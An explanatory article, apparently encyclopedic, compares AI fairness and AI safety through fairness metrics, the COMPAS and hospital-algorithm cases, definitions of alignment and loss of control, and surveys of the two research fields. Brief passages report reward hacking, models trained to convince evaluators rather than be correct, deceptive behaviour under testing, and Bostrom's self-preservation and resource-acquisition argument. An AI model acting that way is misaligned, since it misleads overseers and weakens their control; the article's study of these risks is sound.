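# AI Fairness and AI Safety: How the Two Concerns Overlap, Conflict and Might Be Unified

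## What do AI fairness and AI safety each mean?

AI fairness is the study and prevention of unjust differences in how AI systems treat people or groups. AI safety is the study and prevention of harm from AI systems that fail, that people misuse, or that escape human control. Fairness research developed around software that makes decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or a job interview. Most of it belongs to the wider field of AI ethics, which also covers privacy, accountability and transparency. Safety research began with concern about capable machines with the wrong goals, and some authors still reserve the term "AI safety" for severe risks from highly capable systems. Researchers dispute both definitions, and some disagreements about how the two concerns relate arise because writers define them differently.

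### Measuring fairness

In this example, a lender uses a model to decide on loan applications from two groups of 100 people. The figures are hypothetical and include whether refused applicants would have repaid, which no real lender knows.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | 60 | 40 |
| Of these, approved | 45 | 30 |
| Applicants who would default | 40 | 60 |
| Of these, approved | 10 | 15 |
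| Approved in total | 55 | 45 |

*Demographic parity* requires the lender to approve the same share of each group. The lender approves 55% of group A and 45% of group B, so its decisions fail this criterion. *Equalised odds* requires the groups to have equal approval rates among people who would repay, and equal approval rates among people who would default. The same decisions satisfy this criterion, because the lender approves 75% of repayers in each group (45 of 60 in A and 30 of 40 in B) and 25% of defaulters in each group (10 of 40 in A and 15 of 60 in B).

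Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed equalised odds in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), which raises two objections to demographic parity. First, a lender could satisfy demographic parity by choosing carefully in group A and carelessly in group B, as long as the approval percentages matched. This could easily happen where the lender has little data on group B. Second, demographic parity rules out perfect prediction, because a lender who predicted every default correctly would approve 60 people in one group and 40 in the other. The paper also proposes a weaker criterion, *equal opportunity*, which considers only the people who would repay.

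There is a third common criterion, *predictive parity*, under which an approval should carry the same meaning in each group. Here 82% of approved applicants in group A repay (45 of 55), against 67% in group B (30 of 45). The lender cannot fix this by tuning the model and keep equalised odds, because the groups have different base rates, meaning different shares of people who would repay. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived the equation that ties these quantities together:

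FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

In the lending case, p is the base rate, PPV is the share of approved applicants who repay, FNR is the share of repayers whom the lender refuses, and FPR is the share of defaulters whom it approves. The first factor is 1.5 for group A and about 0.67 for group B. If PPV and FNR are the same in both groups, the lender must approve defaulters in group A at 2.25 times the rate in group B. Demographic parity also conflicts with equalised odds. With these base rates, the only way to satisfy both is to approve repayers and defaulters at the same rate, which makes the model useless.

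Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result about two fairness conditions for probability scores. The first, calibration, is that a score of 30% means a 30% chance of the outcome in each group. The second is that people with the same eventual outcome receive the same average score in every group. Both conditions can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. Even satisfying them approximately requires approximately perfect prediction or approximately equal base rates.

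These results explain a public dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk label. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that the tool satisfied predictive parity. Both sides' figures were correct. In the data, which came from Broward County, Florida, Chouldechova found reoffending rates of 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. With that gap, a tool that satisfies predictive parity must have unequal error rates.

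The mathematics does not settle which criterion should give way. Equalised odds protects creditworthy applicants and harmless defendants from a greater risk of error because of their group. Predictive parity matters more to the banker or judge who has to rely on the result. Both criteria also assume that the recorded outcome is accurate, yet reoffending is usually measured by new arrests, and police do not patrol every neighbourhood equally. Hardt and colleagues acknowledged a version of this problem when they proved that situations with different causes, and different intuitive claims to be fair, can produce identical statistics.

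*Counterfactual fairness* is a definition based on cause and effect. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, called a decision fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different demographic group. Race and gender are examples of sensitive attributes, characteristics on which the decision should not improperly depend. Their example is car insurance. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also tend to prefer red cars. Members of one race also prefer red cars, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that sets prices by the colour of the car therefore overcharges them, even without using race. In a simple linear version of the example, adding race to the model removes the unfairness, because the model can then separate the preference for red cars associated with race from the preference associated with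 aggressive driving. The approach requires someone to specify what causes what, and people can reasonably disagree about that.

Researchers now also apply the word fairness to language models, where the complaint may be that a chatbot demeans a group or answers its members less helpfully. A table of approvals doesn't show these problems, but the counterfactual question of whether the answer would change if the person's group were different is fairly easy to apply here too.

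### Safety, broad and narrow

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) found two conceptions of the field in use. The broad conception covers all research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, including work on accidents, misuse, bias, privacy and robustness (a system's ability to keep working when its inputs change or an attacker manipulates them). The narrow conception covers only catastrophes caused by future systems, whether because the systems pursue goals nobody intended, because people lose control of them, or because someone misuses them on a scale that could kill very large numbers of people.

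The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines AI safety broadly, as did the US AI Safety Institute. The narrow definition is common at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organisations in the field, and on the AI Alignment Forum, a website where safety researchers discuss their work. Harding and Kirk-Giannini suspect that many researchers would endorse the broad definition if asked but use the narrow one in their work.

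Published AI safety research looks broader than the public debate. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 papers, mostly peer-reviewed, and sorted them into eight groups by the risk they addressed. The largest group concerned noisy data and outliers. The smallest, "undesirable behavior", included work on whether an agent would accept correction or rewrite its own code. The review is good evidence that a large body of unglamorous safety engineering exists. It is weaker evidence about proportions, because the search looked for words beginning with "robust", which ordinary statistics papers often use, left out the forums where much of the work on catastrophic risk appears, and stopped in November 2023. However, *Whose Safety?* (2026), a later survey of conference papers from 2020 to 2025, found catastrophic risks almost absent from the peer-reviewed safety literature.

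Official usage of "AI safety" has narrowed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts prepared under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as lost jobs. The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy and copyright, but the 2026 edition leaves these to other bodies and concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) draws the line differently, restricting safety to *unintended* harm and assigning deliberate attacks to the separate field of AI security.

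On the broadest definition of safety, fairness is part of safety, so the definition itself settles how the two relate. Harding and Kirk-Giannini favour this outcome, partly because it would bring people who study discrimination into policy discussions about AI safety. But they concede that some normative questions about AI, such as who may legitimately hold power or what justice requires for people whom AI has harmed, are not mainly about reducing harm. A lender who refuses a woman a loan because of her race wrongs her even if she would have defaulted and ended up worse off with it. Fairness and safety therefore overlap, but neither contains the other. The middle definition of safety, which covers failure, misuse and loss of control, allows us to ask where they overlap.

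### Alignment, control and interpretability

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that current work emphasises behaviour more than inner goals or values. Alignment can fail in at least two ways, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. First, developers usually cannot measure exactly what they want, so they train the system on a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in, which it may satisfy without doing what they wanted. In one experiment, training on human feedback made models better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. Second, a system may learn the wrong lesson even from adequate training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always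 sat in the same spot; when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

The definition leaves open whose intentions count. The same report counts a system as misaligned if its behaviour conflicts with the intentions of its developers, its users, particular communities or society as a whole, depending on context. Those parties often want different things. For example, a hiring model that faithfully copies a prejudiced employer's past choices could be well aligned with the employer but misaligned with almost everyone else.

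Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Official definitions vary in strictness. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes it as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* requires that systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. A model that sometimes ignored a shutdown command would arguably meet the European definition, but it would not meet the report's definition if staff could still cut the power.

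Alignment and control are different safeguards. According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a system perfectly aligned with its developer remains controllable, while strong enough restrictions might contain a misaligned one. Whether restrictions can be strong enough to contain a very capable system is disputed. Alignment with the developer can also reduce the *user's* control, for example when a chatbot refuses an instruction because it was trained to.

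Interpretability means making it possible to understand why a model produces its outputs. Researchers pursue it in two ways. One is to choose a model simple enough to read. For example, a lender might add points for income and subtract them for missed payments, so a refused applicant could check the sum. The other is to keep a complex model, such as a large neural network, and study what happens inside it. Older tools for doing this mostly highlight the parts of an input that had the largest effect on the output. A newer field, mechanistic interpretability, aims for a fuller causal account of the computation. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue for such an account because a capable system might behave deceptively when tested, and because some forms of discrimination depend on how an algorithm reaches its decision as well as on what it decides.

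### Where the two fields came from

Computer scientists were already writing definitions of fairness before the COMPAS dispute. In 2012 Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed that similar people should receive similar treatment, but it remained hard to define who counts as similar. Audits of systems in use then brought the subject to a wider public. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru followed ProPublica's audit with a 2018 test of three commercial programs that infer gender from a photograph. The programs misclassified darker-skinned women up to 34.7% of the time and lighter-skinned men at most 0.8% of the time. Buolamwini and Gebru presented the result at the first meeting of the conference now known as FAccT, for fairness, accountability and transparency, which gave fairness researchers a venue of their own. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and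 Ethics Research*, trace the wider ethics field to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science. Researchers in that field tend to see a biased system as the product of an unequal society, and so to look for remedies in institutions as well as in code.

Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener raised the possibility of losing control of intelligent machines before AI safety was a field. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this worry an influential modern form in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that a highly capable system could have almost any goal, because intelligence need not come with good aims. Whatever its goal, resources and continued operation would help the system achieve it, so the system would have a reason to acquire resources and keep itself running, at humanity's expense if necessary. Bostrom concluded that alignment research has to come before such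 systems exist. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, went further and argued that any superintelligence built with current methods would be uncontrollable and would lead to human extinction.

In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, turned part of this worry into a research programme for machine learning. It focused on accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that nobody intended, and left out superintelligence, which Amodei and colleagues thought encouraged needless speculation. Their example was an office cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because going round it takes longer (a negative side effect), or switch off its own camera so that it sees no mess (reward hacking). It might throw away someone's phone because asking about every object is impractical (a failure of scalable oversight), or try out a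 wet mop on an electrical socket (unsafe exploration). Habits it learned in offices might prove dangerous on a factory floor (distributional shift). The first page lists fairness alongside privacy, security, economics and policy. Amodei and colleagues wrote that they strongly supported work on all of these, but set them aside as a different class of problem.

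## What do fairness failures and safety failures have in common, and where do they differ?

Fairness failures and safety failures can have the same cause, a badly chosen proxy objective. They differ in what counts as a failure. Fairness researchers ask whether some people fared worse than others, while safety researchers ask whether anyone was seriously harmed or whether people lost control of the system. A health-care algorithm that US hospitals used to allocate extra care illustrates both points.

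### One algorithm, two failures

Many US hospitals and insurers run care programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The programmes are expensive, so software helps choose the patients. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one widely used commercial tool. They had its inputs, its predictions and the patients' later medical records, a combination that outside researchers rarely get.

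The study covered primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, of whom 6,079 identified as black and 43,539 as white. The tool scored each patient using the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. The hospital automatically selected patients who scored above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked the doctors of those above the 55th to consider enrolling them.

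At the 97th percentile, black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that, at any given score, black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia. Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated a tool without this gap by replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of black patients among those selected automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

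The gap arose because the tool predicted the next year's medical costs rather than illness. It predicted costs about equally well for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, care for black patients cost $35,541 on average and care for white patients cost $34,059. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for black patients cost $1,801 a year less. Obermeyer and colleagues list likely reasons, including transport, the demands of work and child care, lower trust in the health system, and the way doctors perceive black patients.

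Better cost prediction would not have helped, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose treating one condition costs k dollars a year and a patient goes without d dollars of needed care. A patient with n conditions then costs kn − d, so a patient with a predicted cost of R has (R + d)/k conditions. If black patients go without $1,800 more care than white patients and k is $3,000, black patients will have 0.6 more conditions than white patients with the same score, even if the tool predicts costs perfectly.

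This was a fairness failure because equally ill people's chances of getting extra care differed by race. A common statistical check would have missed it because the tool was well calibrated for cost, so a given score meant roughly the same future spending in both groups. The cost records were accurate, but cost was the wrong outcome to check.

The health-care tool was also a safety failure, in the sense that it failed at its intended task and harmed people. The programme's designers wanted to find the patients who would benefit most. They assumed these were the patients with the greatest needs, and the developers used cost as a stand-in for need. The tool therefore selected patients by cost and passed over seriously ill people. The cleaning robot that switches off its camera so that it sees no mess fails in a similar way, but it finds a loophole through its own actions. The health-care tool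 took no actions and exploited no loophole, because the gap between cost and need was already in the data. People also kept control of the tool, since the hospital could have stopped using it at any time.

Whether the proxy failed depends partly on what the hospitals wanted. One aim of the programmes was to save money, and Obermeyer and colleagues consider cost reasonable to predict for that purpose. A hospital that cared only about finding expensive patients would have got the tool it wanted, and the unequal care would have been only a fairness failure. But these programmes do not cut costs overall. They work mainly by preventing the sudden deterioration that puts people in hospital, so even a hospital trying to save money would have done better to predict avoidable costs.

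Obermeyer and colleagues tested this choice by training three new models in the same way, each to predict a different outcome. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Model trained to predict | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
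| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target moderately changed how well the models found costly or sick patients, and nearly doubled the share of black patients among those selected. The manufacturer repeated the original analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. By one measure, black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers trained the tool on a mixture of health and cost instead, the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

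Human judgement had corrected much less. Of the patients the hospital enrolled, 19.2% were black. If doctors had picked at random among patients with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3%. If they had picked the patients with the worst predicted health within each band of scores, it would have been 26.9%. Doctors are a weak safeguard against a bad objective when they see only the cases a tool selects, with its scores attached.

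A proxy can be inaccurate without being racially unfair. The tool used cost to estimate patients' need for care, so it would have overlooked sick people who rarely saw a doctor even if patients of every race had missed out on care equally. It was racially unfair because the error was larger for one race. An audit that compares groups can therefore uncover a bad proxy only if its errors are larger for some groups than for others.

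Roytburg and Miller observe that safety researchers tend to blame such failures on a badly specified objective rather than on an unequal society. Both explanations fit this case, but they call for different remedies. A better target changes who gets a place on the programme but doesn't address the reasons black patients received less care.

### Changing data and contested values

A system can also pass every test and then fail when the data change, like the cleaning robot that moves from offices to a factory floor. In *Fairness in AI and Its Long-Term Implications on Society*, Bohdal, Hospedales and colleagues (2023) give the medical example of a model trained on images from one brand of scanner and then used in a hospital that has another. They report that most methods for making models fair were designed for data like the training data and fail on different data.

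A model's fairness can change even if its error rates do not. The lender in the earlier example approved 75% of repayers and 25% of defaulters in each group. Suppose a recession halves the number of group B applicants who would repay, from 40 in 100 to 20. At the same approval rates, the lender now approves 15 repayers and 20 defaulters, so the share of approved applicants in group B who repay falls from 67% to 43%. In group A the share is still 82%. The model still satisfies equalised odds, even though approved applicants in group B are now about half as likely to repay as those in group A.

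*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with 1,780 safety papers. Both fields study how changing data affects AI systems, but safety papers mostly examine the loss of performance, while ethics papers mostly examine the loss of fairness. A team that tests for only one may miss the other, because average accuracy can hold steady while accuracy for a small group falls sharply.

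Both fields also have to deal with the choice of whose values a system learns. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh consider work on learning human values and preferences perhaps the most striking overlap between the fields. Developers often train chatbots on people's ratings of possible answers. Suppose 70 of 100 raters find a phrase from a minority dialect rude, and the 30 who speak the dialect do not. A model trained to produce answers that most raters like will avoid the phrase. It has learned correctly by the majority's ratings, but it treats the dialect speakers' ordinary speech as rude.

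This problem is harder to fix than the one in the health-care tool. Hospitals could replace cost with a better measure of illness, but no measurement will show which raters are right when they disagree. Some papers in the survey apply safety methods such as preference learning to the question of whose values a system should follow. Others argue that it may be impossible to combine conflicting values into a single target.

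### Where the two concerns differ

Most fairness criteria compare people with one another, whereas safety requirements often limit harm to anyone. The hospital could have closed its racial gap by giving white patients worse care, which would have improved the comparison without helping any black patient. A limit on the number of patients who come to harm would have exposed the decline. But a system could stay within such a limit while making all its errors on one group.

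The contrast is not absolute. *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (2019) states a minimum standard of fairness as a duty not to harm people through biased or discriminatory outcomes, which sounds much like a safety requirement. Bohdal and colleagues also describe max-min fairness, which treats a model as fairer than another if it makes fewer errors for its worst-served group. Making everyone else worse off does not make a model fairer by this measure.

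Fairness researchers usually study systems already in use, while safety researchers more often reason about agents that nobody has built yet. In their two collections of papers, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that ethics papers have long dealt with injustice and tangible harms, and that safety papers mainly anticipate risks from AI capabilities. This is a difference of emphasis, because most technical safety work consists of experiments on existing models, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out.

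The two groups therefore rely on different evidence. Obermeyer and colleagues could check the tool's scores against what later happened to the patients. A safety experiment on today's models is evidence about a future system only if the two are similar enough, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that this assumption must be defended each time. A catastrophe that has never happened has no outcome records. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) explains that the data for statistical estimates of such risks are scarce or unreliable, so researchers also use scenarios and expert interviews. A fairness researcher may reasonably call a scenario speculative, and a safety researcher may reasonably reply that, for some disasters, outcome data will exist only after the disaster has happened.

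The two fields also favour different remedies. In the survey by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, only the ethics papers discussed involving affected people in design and making institutions more transparent. Most work on mechanistic interpretability, and on monitoring the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, appeared only in the safety papers. On governance, ethics papers focused mostly on liability and accountability, and safety papers on keeping systems robust and reliable. Algorithmic recourse, in which a system's operator tells a person why the system decided against them and sometimes lets them challenge the decision, has little to do with preventing future harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini regard it as valuable even if the explanation does not help anyone improve the model.

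Finally, safety researchers worry more about irreversible harm, and their research on catastrophe mostly concerns harms that would leave no institution able to recover. A hospital can change its tool and enrol an overlooked patient the next year, but if people permanently lose control of a powerful system, they may get no second attempt. Fairness failures can still do irreversible harm to individuals, such as a patient who dies while waiting for care or a defendant who spends years in prison because of a wrong risk score.

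### Does either one imply the other?

A system can be fair by some standards without being safe. For example, a hospital program that calculates insulin doses might give a fatal overdose to one in every thousand patients at random. The program would satisfy demographic parity and equalised odds, and it would treat each patient the same if their race or gender were different, but it would be far too dangerous to use.

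One could object that a program that seems equally dangerous to all patients rarely is in practice. Patients who live near an emergency department may survive the overdose, and richer patients may be able to choose another hospital. One could also object that it is unjust for a company to profit from a risk that patients never accepted. Both are good reasons not to call the program just, but they rely on a wider idea of justice than the statistical criteria measure, and even under that wider idea the program's main fault is that it kills people.

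A system can be reliable and controllable without being fair. For example, a landlord could instruct a screening system to reject every applicant of a particular religion. The system could identify those applicants accurately, never exceed its instructions, keep complete records and shut down on command, yet it would still discriminate severely.

Whether this second system is *safe* depends on the definition. If the developer sold it for checking references, the landlord is misusing it, and most definitions count misuse as a safety problem. If the developer built it to order, the landlord is using it as intended. On the broadest definition, which covers all harm from AI, the system is unsafe because it leaves the rejected applicants worse off. But "safe" then includes part of what "fair" means, and ordinary safety engineering would still not have helped the applicants.

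Roytburg and Miller nevertheless conclude that a truly safe system must be just, and that a just system must be robust and controllable. The landlord's system counts against the first claim unless "truly safe" already includes freedom from injustice, in which case the claim is true by definition and gives a designer no new information. Control can even serve injustice, as when a government uses reliable, controllable surveillance software to persecute a minority.

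There is a better case for saying that justice requires robustness and control. A model that is fair in one hospital but unfair in the next treats some patients unjustly. And if nobody can correct a system, it can keep repeating the same wrong. But it matters who has control. A landlord's ability to switch off tenant-screening software does not by itself help the applicants it rejects.

### Can unfairness build up into a large-scale risk?

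Injustice might still endanger a society through its effects. Bohdal and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which biased models make biased decisions, the decisions change people's lives, and developers train new models on the results. For example, a sentencing tool biased against a group leads to longer sentences for people in that group. Longer sentences make it harder for them to return to ordinary life, so more of them reoffend, and the new figures seem to confirm the original bias. Similar loops in hiring, lending and medicine could reinforce one another, because people in poor health find it harder to study and work.

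Bohdal and colleagues compare this growth to compound interest, with an amplification rate, β, that equals 1 when models pass on existing bias unchanged. If β were 1.1, bias would grow to about 2.6 times its original level after ten generations of models. If it were 0.9, bias would shrink to about a third. The argument therefore depends on β staying above 1. They cite studies in which models made more biased decisions than their training data contained, but those studies cover only one step of the loop. Bohdal and colleagues call for a new science of repeated amplification to investigate the rest.

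People can interrupt the loop, as with the health-care tool, where the new target removed most of the measured bias. But Bohdal and colleagues note that people often discover biases only years after an institution starts using a system. By then the institution may depend on the software, or may lack the staff to replace it.

Bohdal and colleagues go on to argue that unfairness can lead to protest, then to violence and, in severe cases, to civil war. They treat biased AI as one source of tension among several, and expect it to interact with others such as climate change. Their historical examples include the drought that preceded Syria's 2011 uprising and the inequality that preceded the French Revolution. These examples support the view that hardship and exclusion can contribute to revolts, but they do not show how much biased software would add. Bohdal and colleagues suggest a danger to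 civilisation only if civil wars broke out in many countries.

Kasirzadeh sets out a more general version of the idea, the *accumulative* hypothesis, in which a series of smaller disruptions weakens society until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse. Most writing about existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction or of a decline from which humanity could not recover) instead imagines a "decisive" event, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system. In Kasirzadeh's example scenario, set in 2040, manipulation, insecure devices, mass surveillance, unemployment and violations of rights have already damaged trust and institutions. An AI-driven cyberattack on power grids across three continents then causes blackouts, markets crash, divided societies fail to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

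Discrimination plays a small part in Kasirzadeh's account, mainly as unjust profiling within the strand about rights, and Kasirzadeh accepts that not all social risks have existential implications. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) also has a category of accumulative risks, which it divides into the erosion of knowledge, concentration of power, mass unemployment, value lock-in and human enfeeblement, with no separate entry for discrimination. So one can accept that AI risks accumulate and still doubt that unfairness is among the most dangerous of them.

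Kasirzadeh considers two objections to the hypothesis. The first is that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity or its prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the world is now far more interconnected, and cites COVID-19 as a local crisis that quickly became global. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption spreads, but it is weaker evidence that societies cannot recover. The second objection is that the gradual build-up of small harms is too complex to track or predict. Kasirzadeh replies that this complexity is realistic and a reason to develop monitoring and simulations. That is a sensible plan, but the hypothesis will remain very hard to test until someone carries it out.

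*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) makes a different criticism of gradual scenarios, including Kasirzadeh's. It argues that they are unrealistically simple because they ignore how technological progress is embedded in society. Society's response matters for the feedback loop too. People harmed by biased systems can sue, vote or refuse to use the systems before any collapse, and enough of this would lower β. But they may lack the power to do so, which is often why a system could disadvantage them in the first place.

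Long-term studies could help settle whether accumulated unfairness threatens civilisation. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues that safety assessments neglect harms that build up through everyday use. Without assuming that repeated use is harmful, it calls for studies that measure such harms over time and separate cause from coincidence. To study unfairness, researchers could follow the same groups through several generations of hiring or lending models and compare places that adopted the models with similar places that did not. If the gaps between groups shrank wherever institutions audited their systems, the case for a threat to civilisation would be much weaker.

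## How separate are the two concerns in research, law and company policy?

AI ethics researchers and AI safety researchers mostly co-author papers within their own field, and few of those papers discuss the other. Three large surveys of published research support this, but they define safety so differently that their figures are hard to combine. Laws and company policies also tend to treat the two concerns separately. Rules on discrimination mostly apply to uses of AI such as hiring and lending, while rules on catastrophic risk mostly apply to the developers of the most capable models.

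### Who works with whom

To study collaboration, Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and searched them for 114 terms from safety research and 102 from ethics research. They then used a language model to screen the titles and abstracts of the matching papers, keeping those whose main topic was ethics or safety. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They classified papers that used terms from only one list as pure safety (2,874) or pure ethics (2,959), and the other 609 as mixed.

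Roytburg and Miller then drew a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two of these papers, linking any two who had written one together. They report that 83.1% of links stayed within one field. Of the links involving safety researchers, 73.5% were to other safety researchers, and of those involving ethics researchers, 68.2% were to other ethics researchers. The overall share is higher because it combines the links within both fields but counts the links between them only once. For every 100 links between the fields, there were about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics. The network had 1,233 pure safety authors and 1,003 pure ethics authors, so if they had chosen co-authors without regard to field, the overall share would have been about 50%.

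That calculation has no category for the 2,328 authors (51% of the network) whose work used terms from both lists. Roytburg and Miller must have left them out or assigned each of them to one side. We can therefore learn little from the 83.1% about half of the regular authors in this literature, who may be the ones connecting the fields. But using both vocabularies is weak evidence of working in both fields. "Explainability" is on the safety list and "transparency" is on the ethics list, so a paper about explaining loan decisions could easily count as mixed.

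Roytburg and Miller also state in their abstract that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the fields, but their detailed results give this figure for authors. The 5% of authors with the most co-authors lay on 88.1% of the shortest chains of collaboration between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher. Roytburg and Miller conclude that the link between the fields depends on a few people and could easily break. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random among the same authors, the top 5% still lay on 86.4% of the chains. Nearly all of the concentration therefore arises because a few prolific authors generally hold research networks together. When they removed the 100 best-connected people, the share of chains running through the top 1% of authors fell from 58% to zero, but it also fell to zero in the shuffled network, so this result isn't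 specific to the divide between safety and ethics either.

A better sign of separation is the number of steps between authors. Within five steps, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were connected, a real but modest gap from the 21.5% that random labels would produce. Five steps connected 23.6% of pairs of safety researchers but only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers. Ethics researchers were slightly more likely to be within reach of a safety researcher than of one another, which suggests that the ethics field is loosely connected. At seven steps, the difference between same-field and cross-field pairs was no longer statistically significant.

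Co-authorship shows who works together, but researchers can also learn from papers by people they have never worked with. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge this and describe their result as a measure of social and institutional separation. Finding out whether ideas cross between the fields requires examining the papers' content.

### Whether papers discuss the other field

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to score the collection of ethics and safety papers in which they had found several shared topics. The model read the full text of 3,536 of the 3,555 papers and gave each one two scores from 1 to 4. *Engagement* measured how directly a paper addressed the other field's positions or the tensions between the fields. *Integration* measured how far it brought the concerns of both together in one framework. A score of 3 or 4 counts as high, so each paper falls into one of four modes,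 depending on whether each of its scores is high or low.

| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers | Papers in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 96.0% | 94.8% | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 1.4% | 2.7% | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 1.2% | 2.1% | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 1.5% | 0.3% | 32 |

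In compartmentalised coexistence, researchers treat the concerns of both fields as relevant but avoid the disagreements between them. A typical project assigns fairness to one team and alignment to another without examining how the two interact. In critical bridging, researchers address the disagreements and look for joint work, for example by applying preference learning to the question of whose values count. In radical confrontation, researchers reject the other field's way of seeing the problem. One ethics paper in this group argues that worries about loss of control assume abilities that deployed systems often lack.

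The share of papers classed as disengaged, 95.4%, sounds worse than it is. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions, but they put every paper with two low scores in this category, whatever the reason. Shared subject matter does not count as engagement, so an ethics paper about training models on human feedback gets the lowest engagement score unless it discusses what safety researchers think. Most of these papers probably reflect ordinary specialisation, since someone who has found a faster way to detect bias has little reason to comment on existential risk. It is hard to know whether 95% is unusual without a comparison between two other neighbouring fields, such as robotics and computer vision.

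The counts for the three rare modes are also uncertain. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked by hand all 172 papers that the model had first placed in a rare mode, and 100 of the rest. Their agreement with the model, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, which is moderate at best. They then read the model's reasons wherever they disagreed with it and changed their own scores where they found the reasons convincing. This raised agreement to 0.68 and 0.62, but the higher figures are not a fully independent check. If 1% of the papers the model classed as disengaged were in fact bridging papers, the true number of bridging papers would be about 90 instead of 59.

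Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to confront the other field. Safety papers were about twice as likely as ethics papers to include the other field's concerns without discussing the disagreements. About 60% of safety papers never referred to ethics research, while 75% of ethics papers never referred to safety research.

The few papers that do engage concentrate on values and governance. About 31% of the 59 bridging papers dealt with moral reasoning, compared with 10% of disengaged papers. None dealt with robustness against attacks, compared with 20% of disengaged papers. Bridging papers also named discrimination and related harms as a risk more often (47% against 35%). But papers in all three rare modes were less likely than disengaged papers to offer methods for measuring or reducing unfairness (18% to 25%, against 30%). These fairness differences were not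 statistically significant after Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh corrected for the number of comparisons, so they are only suggestive.

The two fields share some common ground that neither has used much. Among the papers in the rare modes, about three-quarters from each field questioned what tests of AI systems can establish. Ethics researchers have written extensively about auditing, yet only one of the 21 ethics papers that bridged the fields discussed public oversight, including audits and incident reports. Thirteen of the 38 safety papers that bridged the fields discussed it.

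### Which field is growing

*Whose Safety?*, by Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro, covers a much larger body of work: all 69,290 papers with usable abstracts that ten leading conferences accepted for their main programmes from 2020 to 2025. A language model classified each paper as ethics, safety, reliability or general machine learning, based on its title and abstract. A second pass, with longer instructions, dropped papers that mentioned ethics or safety only in passing. This left 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers, together 9.2% of the total.

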